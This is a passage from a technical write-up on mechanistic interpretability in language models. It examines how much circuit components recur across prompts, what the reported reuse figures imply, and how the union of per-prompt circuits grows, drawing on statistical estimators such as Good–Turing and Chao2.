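If the circuits were random, each component would appear in about 10% of them, far below the 50% threshold, and reuse would be zero. Even 3.9% reuse is therefore more than chance, but most of the neurons in one prompt's circuit are missing from most other prompts' circuits, so the union must be nearly twice as large as a single circuit, or larger.

The high figure for heads and blocks is partly due to how few of them there are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made of 10% of the model's heads and blocks has 24 components. Under EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these are MLP blocks, depending on the task. Two circuits with 22 MLP blocks each must share at least 18 of them, regardless of the prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, each circuit has 70 components, and on addition these always include all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so 40% of the circuit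 is the same for every prompt. The high scores of MLP blocks on every prompt are informative, but each block in these models contains about 8,000 to 10,000 neurons, and two prompts that use the same block may use different neurons inside it.

### Whether the shared components matter

A component could recur without doing anything for the task. To test this, Li and Subramani set the outputs of the consensus circuit to zero and measured accuracy on new prompts. Removing any large part of a model does damage, so they compared the result with the removal of a random set of the same size and make-up:

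necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

Suppose a model answers 90% of the prompts correctly, 72% after losing the random set and 27% after losing the circuit. Necessity is then (72 − 27) / 90, or 0.5. At K = 10%, average necessity was close to 0.5 for both kinds of neuron circuit and for the EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks. The RelP circuits of heads and blocks reached only 0.11, despite a reuse of 78.4%. Components can therefore recur on most prompts while mattering little more than random ones. The comparison with random sets is also hard to interpret for Gemma under EAP-IG, because when the circuit takes up nearly all the MLP blocks, any random set with the same number of blocks has to include most of the same ones.

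The researchers repeated the test with average activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. Mean necessity changed by at most 0.05 in any row of the table. For heads and blocks, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

The specificity gap measures how specific a circuit is to its task. It is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when the circuits of the other five tasks are removed. For heads and blocks under EAP-IG, the gap is close to zero. Removing the circuit for science questions lowers accuracy on addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. In the Gemma models, the consensus circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI are identical, although one task requires evaluating "and" and "or" and the other requires choosing a name.

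Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six tasks share in Llama 3.2 3B under EAP-IG, which are 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head directs 76% of its attention from the final token to the marker that opens the text, which contains nothing about the task. Another directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, with more on the digits in addition and on the names in IOI. A head like that could be useful for almost any question, so its presence in the addition circuit is little evidence of how the model adds.

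In neuron circuits, by contrast, few neurons recur across prompts, but those that do are much more specific to the task. The neuron circuits of any two tasks overlap with a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for the two sets of ARC questions, which come from the same benchmark.

IOI is an exception, because removing its consensus neurons leaves the model's accuracy on the task unchanged. The model must therefore choose the right name using something other than the neurons that most IOI prompts share.

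### Learned features don't close the gap

Learned features might recur across prompts more consistently than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using 425,984 features from sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the model's residual stream. They scored only the features whose activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, which number between 10,700 and 31,100 per prompt, and took the top 10% of these as the circuit.

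Average reuse under EAP-IG was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and 91 to 100% for heads and blocks. Most of the gain came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. Reuse stayed between 2 and 5% on the two ARC tasks and Boolean Logic. When the consensus threshold was raised to 75%, reuse did not exceed 8.4% on any task. The consensus circuit contained 226 features on average, compared with 2,242 neurons. The feature circuits had similar necessity and specificity to the neuron circuits.

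A large dictionary of features can split one general feature into several narrow ones, which would lower reuse. Ameisen and colleagues saw this on twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew. Li and Subramani tested for this on three tasks by switching to autoencoders four times as large. Reuse stayed the same for CopyColors and IOI and fell slightly for addition, so splitting at this scale doesn't explain the low reuse. However, the smaller autoencoders may already have split the features.

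The features also help explain the IOI exception. Removing the 256 features in the IOI consensus circuit left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, since a prompt's own top 10% contains at least four times as many features as the consensus circuit. But if the 256 consensus features did select the name, removing them should have affected accuracy.

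### Two scoring methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP both find high reuse for heads and blocks and low reuse for neurons, but they mostly select different components. The average Jaccard index between the two methods' consensus circuits for the same model and task is 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Two 20-component circuits with an index of 0.23 share only seven or eight components.

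High reuse across prompts is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right components. A method that overrates MLP blocks would do so on every prompt and so appear very consistent. In Gemma, EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks at K = 10%, while attention heads make up 39% to 81% of RelP's consensus circuit, depending on the task. Both methods are approximations, and nobody has a list of the true components to check them against.

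### Reuse falls during training

If shared components were a sign that a model had learned one procedure for a task, reuse should rise as the model learns. Li and Subramani tested this on OLMo-2-1B, an Allen Institute for AI model with published checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). They used EAP-IG to trace heads and MLP blocks at ten checkpoints, with 500 prompts per task and a strict consensus threshold of 95%.

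Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, which lasted about 4 trillion tokens, reuse was 19 to 26% on IOI, 7 to 19% on addition and 0 to 15% on the other tasks. By the end of that run, the consensus circuit for Boolean Logic was empty.

A final stage of training on selected data raised accuracy on CopyColors from 38% to 98%. During that stage, reuse rose to between 30 and 33% on CopyColors but dropped to 7% on IOI. Reuse has no simple relation to ability here. Early in training, the model was close to guessing on addition, ARC and CopyColors, yet those prompts shared more components than they did later. The early overlap probably reflects general processing of similar-looking text. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 88.6% for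 the other models, because a threshold of 95% excludes many components that a threshold of 50% would admit.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

The subject-verb agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues built in Llama 3.1 8B has about 200 neurons, and it also worked on sentences that weren't used to choose them. A short list of neurons therefore seems able to cover a whole task, although the neuron results might suggest otherwise.

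They used four kinds of sentence and built a separate circuit for each:

| Sentence beginning | Correct verb | Changed version | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

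Each kind of sentence had its own 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs. Besides faithfulness, the researchers measured completeness by setting the neurons inside the circuit to their averages and measuring how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both scores, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. The near-zero completeness score means that few other neurons could replace them.

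A neuron at two token positions counts as two members of the circuit, so the circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. In the sentences about secretaries and cars, for example, one neuron in the middle layers is among the highest-scoring at the subject, at "near" and at "cars". Judging by its strongest activations, it responds to plural subjects in English. Another neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last token before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are in the final layers and seem to deal with the form of the verb.

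The figure of 200 leaves out the attention heads, which keep running as normal. Averaging may also have dropped neurons that, like component A, mattered in only a few sentences.

### How both findings can hold

Li and Subramani put far more neurons into each circuit. They take the top 10%, which is about 23,000 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and 35,000 in Qwen3 4B. If the same 200 neurons produced nearly all of the behaviour on every prompt in Llama, and the other 22,800 were different low-effect neurons each time, reuse would be 200 / 23,000, or less than 1%, even though the important neurons never changed.

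If weak neurons were the whole explanation, reuse should rise steeply as K shrinks. The sizes of the consensus circuits in Gemma 2 2B show how far it could rise, because reuse can't be larger than the consensus circuit divided by the per-prompt circuit. These are the sizes under EAP-IG at P = 50%:

| Task | Consensus neurons at K = 10% (23,962 per prompt) | Highest possible reuse | Consensus neurons at K = 1% (2,396 per prompt) | Highest possible reuse |
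|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 851 | 3.6% | 348 | 14.5% |
| CopyColors | 6,874 | 28.7% | 763 | 31.8% |
| ARC Challenge | 173 | 0.7% | 37 | 1.5% |

For addition, the ceiling is four times as high with the smaller circuits, so weak neurons account for part of the low figure. But even the strongest 1% of neurons mostly differ from one sum to the next. For ARC Challenge, almost no neurons recur at either circuit size. A circuit of 2,396 neurons is twelve times as large as the agreement circuit, so these figures don't rule out a fixed core of 200 neurons, except on ARC Challenge, where only 37 neurons reach even the 50% threshold.

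The variety of the prompts probably explains much of the rest. CopyColors and ARC Challenge both ask for the letter of the right option, and both use corrupted prompts with the options reordered. Yet at K = 10% the consensus circuit for CopyColors has 40 times as many neurons as the one for ARC Challenge. The CopyColors prompts all describe objects and their colours, while the ARC Challenge science questions range over the whole school curriculum. But Gemma 2 2B also answers all the CopyColors prompts correctly and only 57% of the ARC Challenge ones, so variety isn't the only difference between the two tasks.

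The agreement sentences are more uniform than any of these tasks. All the sentences for a given circuit have the same structure, and the correct verb form depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues also measure only the difference between the two forms of one verb. Neurons that help to process the nouns but don't change that difference receive no credit, and can be set to their averages without affecting the measurement.

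IOI prompts also follow fixed templates, but their answers are names, which change from prompt to prompt. A neuron that carries "plural" can help with half of all agreement sentences, while one that helps produce "Mary" doesn't help when the answer is "John". That fits the result for Gemma, where IOI prompts share the features that represent the template but not the ones that select the name.

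## How does the union grow as prompts are added?

The inclusion frequencies of a task's components, meaning how often each one appears in the per-prompt circuits, determine the union's whole growth curve. Even if every per-prompt circuit has about 110 components, the union may stop growing at 150 or pass 6,000. Published overlap figures are too coarse to show which kind of curve a real task has. No study appears to have plotted the size of the union against the number of prompts for heads, neurons, features or edges.

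### From frequencies to a curve

Suppose a researcher draws prompts independently and at random from a task. A component with inclusion frequency p_c is absent from one prompt's circuit with probability 1 − p_c, and absent from all n circuits with probability (1 − p_c)^n. Otherwise it belongs to the union. Adding up these chances over all components gives the expected size of the union:

U(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_c)^n]

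A component with a frequency of 10% has a 65% chance of entering the union within ten prompts and a 99.5% chance within 50. One with a frequency of 0.1% has a 1% chance within ten prompts and a 63% chance within a thousand. For n = 1, each term is p_c, so U(1) is the sum of the inclusion frequencies, which is the mean circuit size s.

Subtracting U(n − 1) from U(n) gives the number of components that the nth prompt adds on average:

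U(n) − U(n − 1) = Σ p_c (1 − p_c)^(n−1)

Each term is the probability that a component appears in the nth circuit and in none of the earlier ones. These terms never increase as n grows, so the expected curve never gets steeper. If a measured curve gets steeper by more than chance would explain, the researcher probably traced the prompts in a meaningful order, such as one template after another.

### Three tasks with circuits of the same size

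Three invented tasks show how different the curves can be. In each of them, a per-prompt circuit has 110 components on average.

- Case A is a fixed procedure with some optional parts. It always uses the same 100 components, and each of 50 others joins in on 20% of prompts.
- Case B is a collection of 2,000 narrow rules with one component each. Every rule applies to 5.5% of prompts.
- Case C is a fixed procedure plus measurement error. The model always uses the same 100 components, but the scoring method also admits irrelevant ones by mistake. Each of 10,000 irrelevant components has a 0.1% chance of entering any given circuit, which adds ten false positives per prompt.

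In case C, for example, the formula becomes U(n) = 100 + 10,000 × (1 − 0.999^n).

| Case | U(1) | U(10) | U(100) | U(1,000) | Added by the 100th prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: procedure with options | 110 | 145 | 150 | 150 | 0.0 |
| B: 2,000 rules | 110 | 864 | 1,993 | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| C: procedure plus errors | 110 | 200 | 1,052 | 6,423 | 9.1 |

The union for the collection of rules in case B levels off, while the union for the fixed procedure in case C keeps growing. After ten prompts, case B's union has more than four times as many components as case C's. Case C's union overtakes it at about 210 prompts and is more than three times as large by 1,000. A flat curve is therefore not reliable evidence of an algorithm, nor is a rising one reliable evidence of many heuristics.

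In case C, the union levels off at 10,100 components, but only after about 10,000 prompts. Until then, errors make up a growing share of it. In these examples, reuse at the 50% threshold would distinguish case B, where it is zero, from cases A and C, where it is about 91%.

Rarely selected components can have this effect without being errors. In a copying task, Makou and colleagues repeated the same search for a circuit and got different edges each time, although the circuits did the same computation. A core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest of their five models. If several edges can replace one another and the search picks among them more or less arbitrarily, the union grows even though the computation stays the same.

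The formula for U(n) requires independent prompts, but the components can depend on one another in any way. For example, the 2,000 components of case B could come in 18 blocks of about 111, with each prompt using one whole block. Every component would still have a frequency of about 5.5%, so the expected curve would hardly change, but the model would have 18 procedures instead of 2,000 rules. The curve from a single run would look different, because the union would grow in jumps of about 111 and stay flat whenever a block came up again. Researchers would normally average over many random prompt orders to get a smooth curve, which would remove this evidence of blocks.

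### Estimating the next addition and the final size

Nobody knows the true inclusion frequencies of a real task, but a researcher who has traced n prompts can count how many components appeared in exactly one of them. Call this number Q1. Each of these components would have been new if its prompt had come last. Averaged over all the prompts that could have come last, the final prompt therefore adds

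Q1 / n

components. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which carries the names of the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Strictly, it estimates what the nth prompt added, and the next one should add the same number or slightly fewer.

In the toy model with three prompts and six components, components C and E each appear in only one circuit, so Q1 / n is 2/3. In case C, about 906 of the 1,052 components in the union after 100 prompts would have appeared only once, which gives an estimate of 9.1 new components per prompt, in line with the table. In case B, about 41 of 1,993 would have appeared only once, which gives 0.4.

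Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a region from lists made at a limited number of sites. The Chao2 estimator, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, also uses Q2, the number of species found at exactly two sites. With prompts for sites and components for species, the estimated final size of the union is

U_obs + ((n − 1)/n) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

where U_obs is the size of the union so far. The idea is that a sample with many components seen once and few seen twice has probably missed many more. The expected values of these counts show why:

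- Never seen: Q0 = Σ (1 − p_c)^n
- Seen once: Q1 = n × Σ p_c (1 − p_c)^(n−1)
- Seen twice: Q2 = (n(n − 1)/2) × Σ p_c² (1 − p_c)^(n−2)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum in the middle line can't exceed the product of the other two sums. Rearranging gives Q0 ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × Q1² / (2 × Q2), and the right-hand side is the amount that Chao2 adds.

The two sides are equal if all the components that vary from prompt to prompt have the same frequency, as they do in all three cases. After only ten prompts in case B, the expected counts are 661 components seen once and 173 seen twice. Chao2 then estimates 864 + 0.9 × 661² / 346, or about 2,000, which is correct.

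The Chao2 estimate can be far too low when components have unequal frequencies. Suppose 1,000 components each appear in 5% of per-prompt circuits and another 10,000 each appear in 0.01%. A researcher who traces 100 prompts would find about 1,094 components, 130 of them once and 82 twice. The Chao2 estimate would be about 1,200, but the true total is 11,000. Nearly all the components found twice are common ones, and they make the sample look almost complete. A high Chao2 estimate is therefore evidence that many components remain unfound, but a low one doesn't show that the union is nearly complete.

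Chao2 also estimates the number of components that the method would ever select, including those the model doesn't need. For case C after 100 prompts, it correctly estimates the union at 10,100 components, but 10,000 of them are errors.

### Curves that look endless

In many collections, a few items are very common and many are rare. Suppose components follow this pattern, and the component with rank r, counting from the most frequent, has an inclusion frequency p_c proportional to r^(−a), with a greater than 1. That component is likely to have appeared after about 1 / p_c prompts, which is proportional to r^a. After n prompts, the union therefore includes most components up to a rank proportional to n^(1/a), and its size grows at about the same rate. In linguistics, Heaps' law describes the same relation between the length of a text and the number of different words in it.

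For a = 2, the union grows roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so doubling the union takes four times as many prompts. For example, if 55 components appear on every prompt and the frequencies of the rest fall as (55/r)², circuits again have about 110 components on average. The union then has about 310 components after ten prompts, 980 after 100 and 3,080 after 1,000.

At 100 prompts, this union is nearly the same size as the one in case C, but it is growing more slowly. The 100th prompt adds about five components here and nine in case C. A researcher who had only the count at 100 prompts couldn't distinguish a long tail of components that the model really uses from a fixed procedure with random errors.

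*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives the growth exponent 1/a from the frequency exponent a under broad conditions. But for texts the length of a novel, simple estimates often put a at about 1 and the growth exponent at about 0.8, although the law predicts a growth exponent close to 1. Counting the union directly is therefore a better way to find a circuit's growth curve than fitting a power law to the frequencies and extrapolating.

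The union can't grow forever, because a model has a finite number of components. If the inclusion frequencies of all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B followed the square law above, the rarest neuron would appear once in 70 million prompts on average. The curve would eventually level off, but nobody would trace enough prompts to see it happen. A narrow task can also run out of prompts before the union includes every component. There are only 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, so the union for that task is complete once a researcher has traced them all, even if the model would use other neurons for larger numbers.

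This situation is common in other kinds of collections. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico, 2026) examined dozens of datasets from language, biology, finance and other fields. In most of them, the number of distinct components was still growing at the largest sample size. The exceptions were financial and genetic datasets, in which people already know almost all the components. The paper also shows that random sampling from sufficiently uneven frequencies produces Heaps' law, which describes power-law growth, without any further mechanism. The unevenness still needs an explanation, but a power-law growth curve is not evidence for any particular one.

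A single, well-organised system can also produce uneven frequencies. Mazzolini, Grilli and colleagues (2018), in *Zipf and Heaps laws from dependency structures in component systems*, modelled systems such as software, where installing one package requires others. They built a network in which each new component depends on a few randomly chosen earlier ones, then picked components at random, along with all their direct and indirect dependencies.

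A small core of components turned up almost every time because nearly everything else depended on it. Outside the core, frequency fell roughly as a power of rank. With 1,000 components and an average of 1.5 direct dependencies each, the paper's approximation gives a core of ten components and a tail that falls with rank r as r^(−1.5). The number of different components grew in proportion to sample size at first, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. The paper doesn't deal with neural networks, but later components in a transformer also build on the output of earlier ones. A long tail of rarely used components could therefore belong to one connected procedure as well as to a set of unrelated rules.

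### What the published reuse figures imply

The reuse figures from Li and Subramani put limits on the union, though very wide ones. They give every prompt's circuit the same size s, and they report reuse R at a consensus threshold of 50%. The average circuit then has (1 − R)s components outside the consensus circuit, so the inclusion frequencies of all those outside components add up to (1 − R)s. Each of these frequencies is below 1/2. It takes more than 2(1 − R)s such components to reach the total. The frequencies inside the consensus circuit add up to Rs, and since none exceeds 1, there are at least Rs components there. Together,

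union > 2(1 − R)s + Rs = (2 − R)s

At the median neuron reuse of 3.9%, the union is larger than about 1.96s. It can't exceed 10s, because each circuit contains the top 10% of neurons. For attention heads and MLP blocks, where median reuse is 88.6% under the same scoring method (EAP-IG), the union is between 1.11s and 10s.

For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the sizes of the consensus circuits give the limits in neurons:

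| Circuit size | Neurons per prompt | Neurons in the consensus circuit | Union is larger than | Union is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 23,962 | 851 | 47,073 | 239,616 |
| Top 1% | 2,396 | 348 | 4,444 | 239,616 |

For the smaller circuits, the upper limit is every neuron in the model, which is more than 50 times the lower limit.

These limits allow very different curves. For top-10% circuits with a reuse of 3.9%, if all the neurons outside the consensus circuit have frequencies just below one half, the union is almost complete after ten prompts, at about 2s. If every neuron in the model takes part and those outside the consensus circuit are equally common, the union reaches 6.4s after ten prompts and almost 10s after 100. With a mixture of common and very rare neurons, the union could still be growing after 1,000 prompts.

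Stricter thresholds hardly narrow the range. Li and Subramani tried ten thresholds from 50% to 100%, and neuron reuse fell below 2% at 75% and to almost zero at 85%. These results confirm that few neurons are common but don't show how rare the others are. Looser thresholds would be more useful. By the same argument as before, more than (1 − R)s / P components lie below a threshold P. For instance, if reuse at a threshold of 10% were 40%, more than 6s neurons would lie below that threshold. Li and Subramani have already traced 1,000 prompts for every task and model, so real growth curves would only require counting the distinct neurons in those circuits as prompts are added.

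The average overlap between pairs of circuits gives one more point on the curve. Two prompts have 2s components between them, minus those they share, so

U(2) = 2s − average number of shared components

Franco and colleagues compute the Jaccard index for every pair of prompts in their IOI dataset to group similar circuits. Pairwise indices and circuit sizes together determine U(2), but not U(3) or any later point. For example, one prompt's circuit might share the same ten components with two others, or a different ten with each.

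To compare circuits, the researchers represent each one as a row of ones and zeros, with a column for every edge that appears anywhere in the dataset. The number of columns is the size of the union, which gives the last point of the curve. For GPT-2 Small, it can't exceed the 10,296 edges they count as possible.

In a separate experiment, they collected signals, their name for what an edge carries, from 100 IOI prompts. They got 13,406 signals in GPT-2 Small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. These totals are probably sums that count a recurring signal once for every prompt it appears in, rather than unions. They work out at 134, 153 and 222 signals per prompt, close to the average of 154, 147 and 215 edges in a single circuit.

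### The nearest measurements

Engineers have measured unions of active neurons to make language models run faster. Some models use ReLU in their MLP blocks, a function that sets a neuron's activation to exactly zero when its input is negative. A computer can skip those neurons. But if it processes several tokens or texts together, it has to load every neuron that at least one of them activates, so the saving depends on the size of the union.

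*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) comes closest to providing a growth curve. It tracks the share of neurons in Meta's OPT-6.7B that have stayed inactive since the start of a text. After 150 tokens of Wikipedia text, about half had never been active. If each neuron had an independent 5% chance of being active at each token, only 0.05% would still be unused after 150 tokens.

In the paper's comparison, which uses the measured activity of individual layers, more neurons stayed unused than random activation would predict. This always happens when some neurons activate more often than others, because many activations repeat neurons already in the union. Neighbouring tokens in one text also tend to share a topic, which slows the union's growth further. Independent prompts would probably add new neurons faster.

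The same paper tests whether the unused neurons matter. After the model had read 128 tokens, the researchers alternated, for example every 16 tokens, between letting it run normally and restricting it to the neurons it had already loaded. Its predictions became only slightly worse with this restriction, but noticeably worse when the researchers restricted it to a random selection of neurons instead. The existing union was therefore nearly sufficient for the next few tokens of the same text.

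*Deja Vu* (2023) studies separate inputs processed in one batch, which is closer to the case of separate prompts. In OPT-175B, the number of different neurons and heads in use grew more slowly than the number of inputs. The paper takes this as a sign of a power law rather than equal frequencies. Slowing growth is weak evidence on its own, because equal frequencies also produce it. In case B, where every component has the same frequency, ten prompts give 864 components instead of 1,100. To support a power law, the observed curve would have to lie below the one for equal frequencies, which is the comparison that *ReLU Strikes Back* makes.

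The union can grow quite differently from layer to layer, which a single curve for the whole model would not show. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) measured the union of active neurons in each layer of OPT-66B at various batch sizes. In the early layers, where an average token activates less than 1% of the neurons, the union stayed small even for large batches. It became progressively larger in deeper layers.

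Shrestha and colleagues also describe the sparsity of attention heads as independent of batch size. Each text has its own stored attention data, so the computer can run a separate selection of heads for each text and never needs the union of these selections. The independence therefore doesn't imply that all inputs use the same heads.

A neuron can be active without affecting the answer, so none of these curves gives the size of a circuit. Setting an inactive ReLU neuron to zero changes nothing, so with zero ablation the union of active neurons is an upper limit on the union of circuits for the same prompts. The limit doesn't hold for patching with a corrupted prompt, because a neuron that is inactive on the clean prompt may be active on the corrupted one.

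Two other studies measure causal effects but vary something other than the number of prompts. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the learned features whose attribution scores exceed a threshold, and plots the count against the size of the feature dictionary. It fits the curve

N(m) = κ × (1 − e^(−m/τ))

where m is the dictionary's size, κ the final count and τ the size at which the count reaches 63% of κ. For general text, κ is about 1,990. The number resembles the union in case B, and the formula has almost the same shape as well, with prompts in place of dictionary size. But the result concerns how many features a larger dictionary reveals. A researcher could hold the dictionary fixed, add prompts, and see a different curve.

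*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports how often edges recur across circuits in vision transformers. For each class of images, the researchers extracted 20 circuits, each from a different set of 128 images, and counted how many circuits included each edge. Of all edges, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the circuits. The circuits became more alike as the researchers used more images for each one. A growth curve requires counts like these, but each circuit here is already an average over 128 images, which tends to leave out rarely used edges.

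### How to measure the curve

A researcher first has to choose the type of component, the scoring method and the rule for circuit size, and keep them fixed, because changing any of them would change the curve of union size against number of prompts. After tracing a circuit for each of N prompts, the researcher can add the circuits to the union one at a time, repeat this in many random orders, and average the union's size at each step across the orders.

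There is also an exact formula for this average. If a component appears in k_c of the N circuits, its chance of being absent from a random selection of m circuits is the number of ways to choose m from the N − k_c circuits without it, divided by the number of ways to choose m from all N:

U(m) = Σ [1 − C(N − k_c, m) / C(N, m)]

Here C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. For the toy model with three prompts, the formula gives 3, 4.33 and 5 components for m = 1, 2 and 3. With the observed frequencies, the earlier formula for U(n) would give 3, 3.89 and 4.33. The last two values are too low because that formula lets the same prompt be drawn more than once. The difference is small when m is much smaller than N.

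The number of prompts limits which components a researcher can find. A researcher needs about 3 / p_c prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a component at least once, where p_c is the fraction of circuits that contain it. A sample of 1,000 prompts is therefore reliable for components that appear in at least 0.3% of circuits, but a curve that flattens by the end of that sample gives little evidence about rarer ones.

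A more direct test is to trace held-out prompts, which were not used to build the union, and calculate what share of their circuits lies outside it. For a union built from 100 prompts, that share would be about 0.3% in case B and 8% in case C.

Better still, the researcher can ablate everything outside the union and check whether the model still answers held-out prompts correctly. In case C, the union contains all 100 necessary components after a single prompt, so the model would do well even while the union kept growing. In case B, the union after ten prompts is much larger, at 864 components, but contains only 43% of the rules that a new prompt needs. Plotting faithfulness on held-out prompts next to the size of the union would separate these cases, whereas a researcher who looked only at size might wrongly conclude that the union in case B was more complete.

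The spread between random prompt orders is a poor error bar for the size of the union. All orders of the same N prompts end at the same union, so the spread shrinks to zero at the right-hand edge of the plot, where uncertainty about the task may be greatest. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original prompts with replacement, makes the union too small, because a bootstrap sample of 1,000 prompts contains only about 632 different ones.

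Separate samples avoid both problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a suitable design for circuits averaged over a dataset. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task, found a circuit for each sample, and compared the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index. For a growth curve, one could split the 10,000 prompts into ten non-overlapping samples and plot a curve for each. The spread between the curves would show how much the result depends on the choice of 1,000 prompts.

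## Do new phrasings call in new components?

A model often uses new components for a new phrasing, but it seems to have a few alternative circuits for a task rather than one for each wording. Researchers can easily miss these alternatives because they generate most datasets by inserting names, nouns or numbers into a handful of templates. Ten samples of 1,000 prompts will give closely matching results if they all use the same templates, even if the model handles other wordings differently.

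### Templates and fillings

A templated dataset is sampled at two levels. Someone picks the templates, usually by hand, and a program then picks the fillings at random. Adding prompts from the same templates improves only the sample of fillings.

Suppose a task has 100 equally common templates. Every per-prompt circuit has 100 components, of which 60 serve all the templates and 40 serve only that prompt's template. The full union then has 60 + 100 × 40 = 4,060 components. How much of it a researcher finds with 1,000 prompts depends on where the prompts come from:

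| Prompts traced | Size of the union |
|---|---|
| 1,000 from one template | 100 |
| 100 from each of ten templates | 460 |
| 1,000, each from a template picked at random | 4,060 |

When ten templates are traced one after another, the growth curve rises in steps. It stays at 100 components for the first 100 prompts, jumps to 140 for the next 100, and so on. Shuffling the prompts removes the steps but makes the curve more misleading. All ten templates will usually have appeared within the first 50 prompts, so the curve is flat at 460 for the remaining 950.

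The Good–Turing estimate fails here too. The 40 components specific to each template appear in all 100 of its circuits, so no component appears in exactly one circuit, and the estimate for the next prompt is zero new components. Counting by template gives the correct estimate. Of the 460 components, 400 appear in only one of the ten templates, so a new template should add about 400 / 10 = 40.

More generally, let p_ct be the inclusion frequency of component c among prompts from template t. If a researcher draws k templates independently and traces m prompts from each, the expected union is

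U(k, m) = Σ [1 − (average over t of (1 − p_ct)^m)^k]

Drawing more prompts from the same templates (increasing m) finds the rarer components of those templates, but finding components that belong to other templates requires drawing more templates (increasing k). For questions about phrasing, 1,000 prompts from ten templates therefore give a sample size of ten.

### Two groups of agreement sentences

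*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traced one circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and compared circuits across templates. The subject-verb agreement prompts came from 15 sentence patterns, some nearly identical, each with a singular and a plural version. The study scored the edges between heads and MLP blocks with CEAP, a refinement of EAP-IG, and chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of a perfect 1. It then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index.

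In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on the other tasks, IOI and completing a range of years. The IOI result for GPT-2 Small is weaker evidence because even circuits of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total, missed the faithfulness target.

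The researchers also ran one prompt's circuit on another prompt. They took "The senators like to watch television shows and", whose circuit had 712 edges, and "The teachers the parent", whose circuit had 754. The two circuits shared 164 edges. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the right form of the verb a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave a difference of 0.07. With the senators circuit, the difference was −0.22, making the wrong form more likely. The reverse swap lowered the difference much less, from 0.35 with the full model to 0.26 with the teachers circuit on the senators prompt.

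These two prompts may need different circuits because they offer different clues. The senators sentence already contains a verb in the right form, "like", which the model could imitate. The teachers sentence has no earlier verb, and the model has to match the second noun and ignore the first. Linguists would class both as agreement, but the problems differ enough that two circuits are not surprising.

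### Does an unlimited number of templates mean an unlimited number of circuits?

The researchers draw the much broader conclusion that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in an effectively unlimited number of ways and different templates activate different circuits. If so, they add, nobody can be sure how changing a known circuit will affect the model's answers to an unfamiliar phrasing.

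The first part of this argument also needs the premise that new templates keep bringing in new circuits. The paper's own agreement result is evidence against this, since its 30 templates fell into two groups. A model with a fixed set of components can process the unlimited number of sentences that a short grammar can generate. If every further agreement template fell into one of the two groups, a researcher could find most of the components from a few templates in each group, even though the list of templates is endless.

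Knowing that a model has finitely many components doesn't help much, because the whole model is always a complete circuit for any task. A complete circuit is useful only if it is much smaller than the whole model. Also, 30 short, textbook-like patterns are not a random sample of how people write. Even if they were, and all 30 had fallen into known groups, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of phrasings outside those groups would still be almost one in ten.

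The warning about changing a model's behaviour therefore holds, even if the claim of impossibility doesn't follow. A change that works on known templates needs testing on new ones, and the researchers suggest using the overlap between template circuits to judge how far to trust the change. They also propose redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have a small union, but the number of tasks would grow instead.

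### Name order, wording and language

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern on IOI with ACC++, which traces the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. In their prompts, the name that the model should predict came either first or second in the opening clause ("When Mary and John went to the store" or "When John and Mary went to the store"), and the rest of the sentence followed one of 15 wordings.

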